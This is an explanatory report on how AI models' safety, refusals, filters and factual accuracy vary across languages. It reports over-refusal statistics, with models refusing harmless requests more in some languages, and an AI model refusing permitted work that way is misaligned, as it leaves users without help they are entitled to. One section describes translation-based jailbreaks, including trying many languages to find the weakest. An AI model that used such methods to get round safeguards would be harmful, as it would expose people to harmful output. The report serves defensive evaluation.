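Training an assistant to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse ordinary questions. A mother who asks in Amharic about leftover tablets needs an answer, but an assistant made more cautious in Amharic may refuse to give her one. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two releases of the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, on translated prompts. Its unsafe response rate fell from 10.1% to 1.9% between the releases, while over-refusal rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Safety training may not account for the whole change, since the releases may differ in other ways.

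Counting refusals misses some of the usefulness lost to safety training, because a cautious model can also answer and leave out something useful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured this loss by comparing four larger open-weight models with versions that no longer refused. Both versions answered harmless prompts that sounded sensitive, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5 mini chose the more helpful answer. The more often it chose the version that no longer refused, the more usefulness the safety training had removed.

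In most cases, the models lost more helpfulness outside English. On the prompts closest to being harmful, most of the loss came from refusals. On the other two sets of prompts, the models refused about equally often in every language, and the answers differed mainly in how much practical detail they gave. Chinese users lost more helpfulness than English users for nearly the same improvement in safety.

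In most of the other cases, Yoon and colleagues found a "double penalty", with more needless refusals and a smaller improvement in safety than in English. A smaller improvement does not always mean weaker protection, because a model that gave fewer unsafe answers in Thai to begin with had less room to improve. All six languages have far more text online than Amharic or Yoruba, so the rate of needless refusals in those two could be quite different. Qwen3-32B had few needless refusals in some languages, but only because it seldom refused anything there. Training it to refuse more reliably in those languages would probably increase needless refusals too, unless the training also taught it which alarming questions it should answer.

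## Translation used to get around refusals, and the filters meant to stop it

When an Amharic speaker runs into a weak safeguard in her language by accident, a bad answer mostly hurts her and those around her. Someone who knows no Amharic can exploit the same weakness on purpose by writing a harmful request in English, putting it through a free translation program, sending the Amharic version and translating the reply back. The attacker and the victim may both live far from Ethiopia.

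An ordinary user is exposed to the unsafe response rate in their own language, but an attacker can look for the language in which the model is weakest, including languages the company does not claim to support. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering a certain harmful request in each of 30 languages. Someone who tried all 30 would have a 45% chance of getting an answer if the attempts were independent, but the real chance is lower because a model that recognises a request in one language often recognises it in others. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* therefore recommends that the European Union start by asking developers how well their models work in its 24 official languages, but ask about resistance to jailbreaks in all natural languages.

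Researchers distinguish plain translation from code-switching, which mixes languages in one message, and from changes of script, such as writing a language in an unfamiliar alphabet.

### From GPT-4 to current models

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that translating harmful requests into languages with little available text could get them past GPT-4's refusals. A year later, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* examined five leading models and found that GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted more harmful requests in languages with less web text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear trend.

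Some newer models show no gap in the languages tested. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on the same prompts in English and three other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and overall. The other 12 averaged 0.03 lower overall than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall. English prompts make up a quarter of the overall score, so the model's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

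Translating a harmful prompt from English can even make it less likely to work. The Grok and DeepSeek models that Zhang and colleagues tested were least safe in English, and Neuwinger and colleagues found the same for a Llama model on two sets of prompts. But an attacker needs only one language that works, and a perfect score in four languages is weak evidence of safety in the thousands of others.

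### Whether the answer is worth having

A harmful answer in broken Yoruba may be useless to the person who asked for it. The best evidence on this comes from a test set that Azime, Alabi and colleagues published in *AFRIGUARD* (October 2026), with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular countries, such as fraudsters posing as the UN refugee agency in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each. In the Goma scenario, one safe prompt is a question about how to register a charity there, and an unsafe one is a request for a fake appeal for donations. Three native speakers labelled each prompt, and annotators corrected the machine translations. Because the safe and unsafe prompts share a setting, a model cannot do well by reacting to the topic alone.

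GPT-5.6 Sol graded ten models' answers on how well they handled the risk and on language quality. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
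| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The weakest models often failed to help only because their replies were garbled, incomplete or off topic. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and do not count it as safe behaviour. An attacker gains little from such a model, like the three in the Somali test that could barely write the language. GPT-5.6 Luna writes well in African languages and handles nearly all the risks. The most dangerous model is one fluent enough to give useful help in a language but not yet reliable at refusing in it.

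The safety scores also fall when a model needlessly refuses a safe prompt, so they do not measure how often an attacker would succeed. The judge comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, though reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba accepted 87% to 96% of its labels. Marking an answer as unsafe also does not involve testing whether its instructions work.

A model's poor fluency in a language is weak protection for two further reasons. First, models sometimes reply in English to a question in another language, which gives an attacker an answer unaffected by the model's weakness in that language. In the joint government exercise *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, one model did this for 35% of Farsi prompts. Second, some harmful text works despite mistakes. Technical instructions may fail if one quantity is wrong, but a scam message in Hausa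 can contain errors and still deceive a Hausa speaker.

### A filter on each side of the model

Companies can use filters to back up the model's own refusals. A guard filter checks whether each request is safe before it reaches the model, and often labels it with a category such as fraud or self-harm. The company's software then blocks the request, lets it through or sends it for a stricter check. The model can still refuse a request that gets through. If it answers, a second filter checks the answer before the user sees all of it. Some filters wait for the complete text, while *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of Alibaba's filter that checks the answer as the model writes it and can flag a problem partway through.

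The second filter can catch a request that the first missed, since an answer with harmful instructions may be easier to recognise than a disguised question. But if both filters and the model are weak in the same language, the effects compound. Suppose that in English each filter misses 10% of harmful text and the model answers 5% of harmful requests. If the three fail independently, 0.05% of harmful requests (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1) produce an answer that reaches the user. If each fails three times as often in Amharic, the figure is 1.35% (0.3 × 0.15 × 0.3), or 27 times as high. In practice, a request that gets past one layer will probably get past the next, so more would get through in both languages.

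False alarms accumulate as well. Two filters that each wrongly stop 5% of harmless conversations will together stop up to 10%.

Most researchers rate filters with a single number, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter that is usually right about what it flags can still miss most harmful prompts. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 95% on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, meaning that 95% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it caught, was only 29%. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 45%. On a separate set of model answers, it caught 57% of the harmful ones.

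### Filters that read many languages

Filters trained mainly on English can lose more than half their F1 score in other languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares several on the RTP-LX prompts.

| Filter | F1, English | F1, average of all languages |
|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 42.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 43.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 92.1 | 85.0 |

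The last two, which their makers trained on many languages, keep most of their English score in other languages. Llama Guard scores badly in English too, so its low recall has little to do with language. It may use a narrower definition of harm than the test does.

However, training on more languages can also make a filter flag harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a filter trained on about 1.2 million prompts in 46 languages. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples, so the filter learned to associate non-Latin script with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers then translated a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. The table shows false alarms (harmless prompts flagged)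 and missed harm (harmful prompts passed) for the two sizes of the filter.

| Languages | False alarms, small | Missed harm, small | False alarms, large | Missed harm, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
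| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Indian languages and Nepali | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

If 1,000 messages in Indian languages included 10 harmful ones, the small filter would, at these rates, block about 9 of the 10, along with 678 of the 990 harmless ones. Ordinary users would probably have fewer harmless messages blocked. The same filter had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on public English tests, which suggests the harmless prompts used for this table are unusually hard. The gap in false-alarm rates between language groups is still very large. The developers partly blame a shortage of harmful training examples in the two worst groups, but harmful examples made up an even smaller share of the European data, where false alarms were rarest. The table also leaves out the seven African languages in the training data.

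One way to reduce the training needed is to train a filter on a few languages and rely on their similarities to others. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how a multilingual model represents them, then trained a small filter on 13 of the languages, drawn from across the groups. Its average F1 was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 lower-resource languages that were not in its safety training. In a separate experiment, a filter trained only on Hindi did slightly better in Sindhi than one trained on Sindhi. But all the non-English tests were machine translations, and the filter scored only 56.8 on a set of prompts collected to reflect particular cultures.

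Two test sets built for African settings show that filters still need much improvement. On the AfriGuard prompts, nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1 or less in the African languages. Of these, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the others mostly flagged safe ones. Large general-purpose models did better, as did a 9-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages, which scored 90.6. No model reached 60 when it had to name the type of harm. Azime and colleagues also trained their own 270-million-parameter filter, which performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. Its training prompts came from the same process as the test prompts, so it may do less well on messages from real users.

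*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a filter can apply local rules. The questions came from 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for an assistant, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers then machine-translated the rules and conversations into African languages and kept ten languages for the test. The table gives F1 scores for four specialised filters and one general-purpose model, DeepSeek-3.1.

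| Model | Everything in English | African conversation, English rules | African conversation and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Llama Guard and PolyGuard check for a fixed list of harms. A conversation can break a local rule without involving any of them, which may explain the two filters' low scores even in English. The other three filters apply whatever rules they are given. They did better when the rules stayed in English, so a company may not need to translate its safety policy into Igbo to check conversations in Igbo. Bad translation could account for part of this difference. Before Abdullahi and colleagues removed the worst examples, the Igbo rules averaged 43 out of 100 for quality,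 compared with 92 for the conversations. Only 98 of the 388 Igbo pairs were good enough to keep.

### Translating everything into English first

The alternative is to translate each message into English and run an English filter on the translation. A company then needs only one good filter, and can replace it without collecting new examples in dozens of languages.

Translating prompts into English before filtering them can work better than using a multilingual filter, if the translation is good. Bansal and Mishra's multilingual filter scored 81.8 on prompts in Indian languages and 84.9 on English translations of them. WalledGuard, a filter of about the same size trained only on English, scored 88.1 on the translations. The AfriGuard results give a rough upper limit on what translation could add for African languages, because its English prompts are the originals and so stand in for perfect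 translations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English, and a real translator would recover only part of that gap.

Results are much worse when the translator is weak. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a system that detects a text's language, translates it into English with a small model trained for the purpose, and then classifies the translation. It was right 97.2% of the time on English text and 70.4% across 132 languages. The researchers traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. Even in Spanish and French, X-Guard scored only about 70%, while Llama Guard 3, which classified the text without translation, scored 81% and 87%. X-Guard did better on prompts that mixed several languages, because it translated them part by part. It classified 83 of 100 such prompts correctly, compared with 62 for Llama Guard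 and about 50 expected from guessing.

Translation errors can also hide the harm in a prompt. *CultureGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual filter, checked for this by translating its examples back into English and comparing the safety labels. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* examined 19 harmful prompts that models had accepted in Latvian and found that 2 had become harmless in translation. Slang and local references are especially easy to lose. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that translation removed context that models needed to detect hateful memes, although memes differ in many ways from requests to an assistant.

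A translator built on a language model may also refuse to translate a harmful message, as Claude did in Garg and colleagues' test, or soften it without saying so. The *HaloGuard* developers found a Swahili refusal in their training data, labelled as a harmless prompt. In a live system, the English filter would check such a refusal instead of the translated message and let the original through. Automatic checks on translations are unreliable in the languages where they are most needed. In one trial, the developers' checking model rejected 29 of 30 harmful Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate, so they switched that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

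Translation errors also affect multilingual filters, because most of them learn from translated examples. *Opir* (2026) and *IndicGuard* (2026) both describe training data made this way. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation by generating examples directly in each language from local regulations, but none of its 13 language settings, which include Japanese and Canadian French, covers a low-resource African language. Filters trained on translations take in these errors once, during training, when developers have time to look for them, whereas the English-first method can introduce a new error in every message.

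Translation also takes time. A classifier only has to output a verdict, while a translator has to write out the whole message, and then the whole answer if the second filter also works in English. *Opir* uses small models that can check a text of moderate length in under 10 milliseconds, and Bansal and Mishra report that their filter runs more than ten times as fast as large ones. A company could run a fast multilingual filter on every message and translate only the doubtful ones. This would limit the delay, but it would not catch harmful messages that the fast filter confidently passed.

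Some developers instead instruct the model to "think in English" before it replies. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* cites evidence that this can improve safety but make the model less effective at tasks that depend on the user's own language.

### Finding the layer that failed

Testing the finished product shows what users experience, but not which part needs repair. For example, two services might each have one filter in front of the model.

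| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the filter misses | 10% | 80% |
| Harmful requests the model answers when tested alone | 40% | 5% |
| Harmful requests the product answers | 4% | 4% |

Service A depends almost entirely on its filter, so anyone who gets past it, or uses the same model without it, will get answers to 40% of harmful requests. Service B looks equally safe but relies almost entirely on the model's own refusals, so a better filter could remove most of its remaining failures.

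The cause of a needless refusal is just as hard to identify from outside. While choosing a judge for their study, Azime and colleagues asked several commercial models to grade answers, and some requests failed or were blocked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, this happened for 5% of unsafe prompts in English and 36% of those in African languages, but never for safe prompts. With Claude Fable 5, it happened for 3% of safe prompts in English and 11% of those in African languages. The counts don't show whether the model itself declined these requests or a filter around it stopped them.

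A developer can separate the effects of the model and each filter by running the same harmful and harmless prompts through the model with its filters off, through each filter alone, and through the complete product. If the product refuses to answer the mother who asks in Amharic about leftover tablets because the first filter blocked her message, the model never received it, and training the model to be more helpful in Amharic would not help her.

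## Whether facts are as accurate in other languages

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct founding year, 1992, for Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, when asked in Hindi, but often gets it wrong in Hebrew. The question is harmless, so refusals and filters don't explain the errors.

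If an assistant gives different years for the same event in Hindi and Hebrew, at least one answer must be wrong. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, since an assistant might give the same wrong year in every language. Some answers should differ, however, because the facts depend on the country. A 17-year-old can vote in Brazil but not in Portugal, although people in both countries speak Portuguese. An assistant that doesn't know where the user lives should ask or give both rules. Testers can avoid mistaking such differences for errors by naming the country in the question, since the voting age in Brazil is the same whatever language someone asks in.

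### What happens to a fact learned in one language

The facts a model learns in pretraining are spread across its parameters, not stored in a list it can look up, and are partly tied to the words in which they appeared. To answer in a language other than the one it learned a fact in, the model has to recognise the name in the question, recall the fact and put the answer into the user's language. It can fail at any of these steps.

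Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much of a fact crosses over during pretraining. They trained bilingual models from scratch and added documents containing 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Because these facts existed nowhere else, the researchers could control how often each one appeared in each language, from never to about 1,000 times. They then asked multiple-choice questions and fitted a formula to the results. For questions in Arabic, it is

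accuracy = baseline + a × (appearances in Arabic) + b × (appearances in English)

value of an English appearance = b ÷ a × 100%

A value of 100% would mean that training on a fact in English helps the model answer in Arabic as much as training on it in Arabic does. Averaged over both directions, the value was 0.9% for a small English-Arabic model and 1.9% for an English-Russian one. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%, so 1,000 appearances of a fact in one language helped about as much as 59 in the other.

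Gaber and colleagues trace much of this to languages using different tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each token had a different number in the second copy. To the model, these were two languages with the same grammar and no words in common. The value of a fact's appearance in the other copy was −2.6%, effectively zero, so separate tokens alone are enough to stop facts from carrying over. When the researchers made matching tokens share half of their internal representation, the value rose to 82.7%. For real Arabic, replacing each word with an English equivalent from a dictionary raised the value only from 0.9% to 12.6%, so other differences between the languages must matter too.

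Models that have already finished pretraining are better at carrying new facts from one language to another. In *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) trained such models on questions and answers about 400 invented people. The training covered everyone in English and half of them also in a second language. The researchers then asked about the other half in the second language. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered 46.8% of these questions correctly in French, 46.1% in Italian, 27.9% in Polish, 26.6% in Chinese and 14.9% in Japanese. No model reached 50% in any language, and some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each invented person lived in one of only 20 cities. Training Llama on more Polish text beforehand raised its Polish score to 42.4%, but extra Chinese text made almost no difference to its Chinese score.

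Lasik and colleagues also tested the models on real people and got a very different result. When Llama answered a question correctly in English, it also answered correctly in another language 89.8% to 93.8% of the time, depending on the language. This does not show that the model transferred the facts from English, because it may have been trained on text about the same people in several languages. Consistency on well-documented facts is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles facts recorded in only one language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed Persian text about the people and things in their questions from the training data, and found that most of what the model had learned in English was not accessible in Persian.

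Writing systems also matter. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five open-weight models on questions about local matters around the world, such as a question in English about a Serbian monastery. After controlling for question difficulty and how well each model reads each language, they found that models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question used the same script as the language the fact came from. Whether the two languages were related made no significant difference. This fits the token explanation, because languages that share an alphabet also share many tokens. But script is not the only factor, because Polish uses the Latin alphabet and still did little better than Chinese in Lasik and colleagues' test.

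Names cause part of the loss of accuracy across scripts. When Bandarkar and colleagues gave three of the models the key name in its original spelling, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the rest. The test may slightly exaggerate the script penalty, because a rare name may have no settled spelling in another script.

### Missing facts and unstable answers

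Piratla and colleagues argue that large commercial models usually have the fact but are less confident of it in the second language. They tested this with questions from *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and Malkin, 2025). Each question is about a Wikipedia article that exists in only one of 12 languages, and is translated into the other 11. Guesses about Kreeda Bharti in Hebrew clustered around 1992, whereas those of a model that lacked the fact could fall in almost any century.

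The researchers asked each question ten times in each language and pooled the answers. For about 90% of the questions, the pooled answers in the two languages differed no more than two correct answers would differ from each other. In a further experiment with Gemini 2.0 models, keeping names in their original language closed 60% to 70% of the accuracy gap.

These results seem to contradict those of Gaber and colleagues, but the models are very different. In the pretraining experiments, larger models transferred facts between languages better, and commercial models are far larger than 7 billion parameters and go through further training. Commercial models do carry some facts across languages. For example, Gemini correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although the site's name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Piratla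 and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not hold for languages with little training text. Missing knowledge is still a plausible explanation for errors in Amharic or Yoruba.

An unstable answer can be as bad for a user as a missing one. If she asks once and gets a wrong answer, the average of ten answers doesn't help her. Removing the randomness doesn't solve this. In one trial with its usual settings, Gemini gave years for Kreeda Bharti that averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years. With randomness switched off, it answered 1986 every time.

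Supplying translations of the question helps somewhat. ECLeKTic's main score measures how often a model is right in both the original language and another one. Adding five translations to the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 50.9 to 54.8 and DeepSeek-R1's from 23.7 to 35.7, but an ordinary user wouldn't have these ready-made translations. Having the model translate the question into English helped DeepSeek-R1 about as much but slightly lowered GPT-5's score.

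A model can also recall a fact correctly but state it wrongly. Piratla and colleagues cite research suggesting that models often work out an answer in a form close to English, then make a mistake when they convert it into the user's language.

### What the exam scores show

Current models do very well on multilingual exams. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averages 94.0% on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model averages 93.0% on MILU, which covers English and ten Indian languages and includes more questions about Indian culture.

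As with Anthropic's safety results, a model's average score could be high even if it does poorly in one language. For Anthropic's newer models, its *Multilingual support* gives separate Global MMLU results for 14 languages besides English, each as a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
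| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The strongest model has nearly closed the gap on this exam, but the smaller ones have not. That matters because a service for people with little money is likely to run on a cheap model. Giving scores as percentages of the English score makes the difference look smaller than it is. If Haiku scored 90% in English, it would score 78.3% in Yoruba, and its share of wrong answers would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%.

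The results leave out up to 1.7% of the questions in each language, because a safety filter blocked them or the model gave no answer. That is more than Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba, so counting those questions as wrong could noticeably change the gap. Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting, which many everyday conversations don't use. The published table omits Igbo and Chichewa, so it may not include the weakest language in the exam.

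Even so, progress has been fast. In 2024, OpenAI gave its models a translated test of school science questions. GPT-4o scored 94.8% in English, 86.5% in Swahili, 71.4% in Amharic and 65.8% in Yoruba. Its Yoruba score was 69% of its English score, compared with 98.5% for Fable 5.2 on Global MMLU. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

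Most of Global MMLU was translated from an English exam with a strong American slant, and translation doesn't make it a test of local knowledge. INCLUDE draws its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% on Global MMLU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, so its error rate was about 40% higher on INCLUDE. Part of the difference may be because INCLUDE has harder questions or a different mix of languages.

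### Choosing an answer and writing one

A multiple-choice question puts the correct answer in front of the model, already spelled properly in the user's language. The model doesn't have to recall a name across scripts or find the right words. It can also guess. With four options, a model that knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest would know

share known = (score − 25) ÷ 75

By this formula, GPT-4o's 65.8% in Yoruba corresponds to knowing 54% of the answers, and its 94.8% in English to knowing 93%, so the gap widens from 29 points to 39. Models don't guess entirely at random, but the calculation shows how the format can inflate a model's score in its weaker languages.

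Scores can be much lower when models answer in their own words. Piratla and colleagues tested five models on ECLeKTic, and the highest score without the help of translations was 51.3, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The format only partly explains the low score. The questions are also obscure, and a model that can't answer a question in any language loses as many points as one that can answer it only in Hindi. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

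Ordinary exams don't penalise a confident wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first on a test of factual recall but only 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving wrong answers when they don't know. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters as Fable 5.1, declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Confident mistakes are harder to catch for users with few reliable sources in their own language.

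In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) trained classifiers to detect invented content and used them to check answers from five open-weight models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, up to 60% of answers contained invented content, and the rate was highest in Icelandic. Larger models generally had lower rates, but these were still higher in the languages with less text.

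The classifiers learned from artificially created errors, so their mistakes may vary by language, as an LLM judge's do. Adding languages to a model also does not guarantee better answers in them. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models covering more languages tend to hallucinate more. This finding is a correlation, and the models also differed in other ways.

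### News answers from finished products

The largest test of factual accuracy in assistants as the public uses them is the European Broadcasting Union and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which covers answers to questions about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found a significant issue, defined as one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers.

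Sourcing was the most common problem. According to The Sofia Globe's *Study*, a news report on the findings, 31% of answers had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reported that 81% of all answers had some problem, including minor ones.

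The EBU found these failures in every language it tested, though not necessarily at the same rate. Journalists in different countries may grade more or less strictly, which makes it hard to compare languages. Most of the broadcasters are European, so the study provides little evidence about languages such as Hausa or Amharic. Companies have released new models since the study, and the assistants had already improved somewhat between an earlier BBC study and this one.

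A smaller test from August 2026 was more encouraging. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions they had written from false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question falsely assumed that Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. The chatbots repeated fewer false claims than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*. The test compared products rather than languages, so a Hausa speaker can't assume that the same chatbots would correct the same claims in Hausa.

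### What web search changes

Many assistants can search the web and answer from the pages they find. This can make up for poor recall, because the model only has to understand the page. An assistant that reads Amharic fairly well but remembers few facts in it would gain the most. Piratla and colleagues tested their models without search, so a product with search might answer many of the same questions correctly.

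The benefit depends on what the search finds. Pages in languages with little text online are more likely to be nonsensical, and a single bad page can determine the answer when there are few others to compare it with. False stories in these languages also face less competition. Chatbots can use poor sources even in well-covered languages. In September 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

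An assistant can search in English instead and translate what it finds. This should work well for the boiling point of a chemical. But English pages about a local election in Ethiopia may be out of date or nonexistent, while the official notice is in Amharic. The assistant also has to get names right, and the results of Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that it should search for a place or person in the original script as well as in English letters. If it finds no official source, it should say so instead of filling in the details from memory.

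Searching in the user's language can cause a different error when several countries share that language. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, so a search in Portuguese may return mostly Brazilian pages. A 17-year-old in Lisbon who asks whether she can vote could get a fluent, well-sourced answer that is correct for Brazil but wrong for Portugal.

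## Whether health answers are as correct and consistent

The right answer to a health question can depend on the country, because countries approve different drugs and follow different treatment guidelines. An answer also has to include enough information for the reader to act on. An assistant's answers may be both correct and complete in one language but only one of these in another, so researchers grade several qualities separately.

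### What graders look for

A correct answer agrees with medical evidence. Graders usually check this by comparing the answer with one written by a doctor or with a published treatment guideline. A complete answer includes everything the person needs. Researchers measure consistency by asking the same question several times and seeing how much the answers vary. They measure agreement between languages by asking the question in two languages and checking whether the answers give the same advice.

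Suppose a woman has been taking a cold remedy and asks whether she can also take paracetamol for a headache. In one language, the assistant replies that adults can take two 500-milligram tablets up to four times a day. In another, it adds that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so she should check the packet and count that dose towards the daily limit. Both answers are correct, so a grader who looked only for false statements would pass both, even though she would take two tablets after the first answer and might take none after the second because she had checked the packet.

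How complete an answer should be also depends on who is asking. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), Indian community organisations said that community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and carers wanted longer, more reassuring ones.

Clinicians don't always agree on a grade either. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians in Rwanda scored answers on 11 criteria. Agreement between pairs averaged 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A small difference in scores between two languages may therefore come from the graders.

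### The gaps in 2023 and early 2025

Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison, in *Better to Ask in English*. They took 2,070 English health questions with expert answers, translated them into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and put them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 then compared each of its own answers with the expert's. The table combines the results for their three sets of questions.

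| GPT-3.5's answer, compared with the expert's | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complete and appropriate | 89.7% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Less complete and appropriate | 5.7% | 11.4% | 11.7% | 28.3% |
| Neither similar nor contradictory | 4.0% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Contradictory | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Contradictions were ten times as common in Hindi as in English, but most of the drop in quality came from less complete answers. Medical experts checked about 100 labels in each language and agreed with 94% to 95% of them in English and Spanish, 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese. However, the researchers could find only one expert for Hindi.

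Jin and colleagues also asked each question ten times. Depending on the measure of similarity, answers to the same question were up to 9% less alike in Spanish than in English, 28% less alike in Chinese and 51% less alike in Hindi. In a third test, the model had to judge whether a proposed answer to a question was right. It did about as well in Spanish as in English, but its score was as much as 15% lower in Chinese and 23% lower in Hindi.

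In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (January 2025), Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues asked four models 426 questions about diseases and compared the answers in German, Turkish and Chinese directly with those in English. GPT-4o split each answer into five parts and checked each part against its English counterpart. The table shows how often the two were inconsistent, as a range across the three languages.

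| Part of the answer | Two versions of GPT-4o | Llama 3 and Command R+ |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the answer | 15–29% | 26–38% |
| Benefits and outcomes | 31–46% | 52–63% |
| Guidelines and evidence | 38–53% | 65–78% |
| Advice to consult professionals | 43–55% | 66–83% |
| Caveats for individuals | 60–69% | 72–86% |

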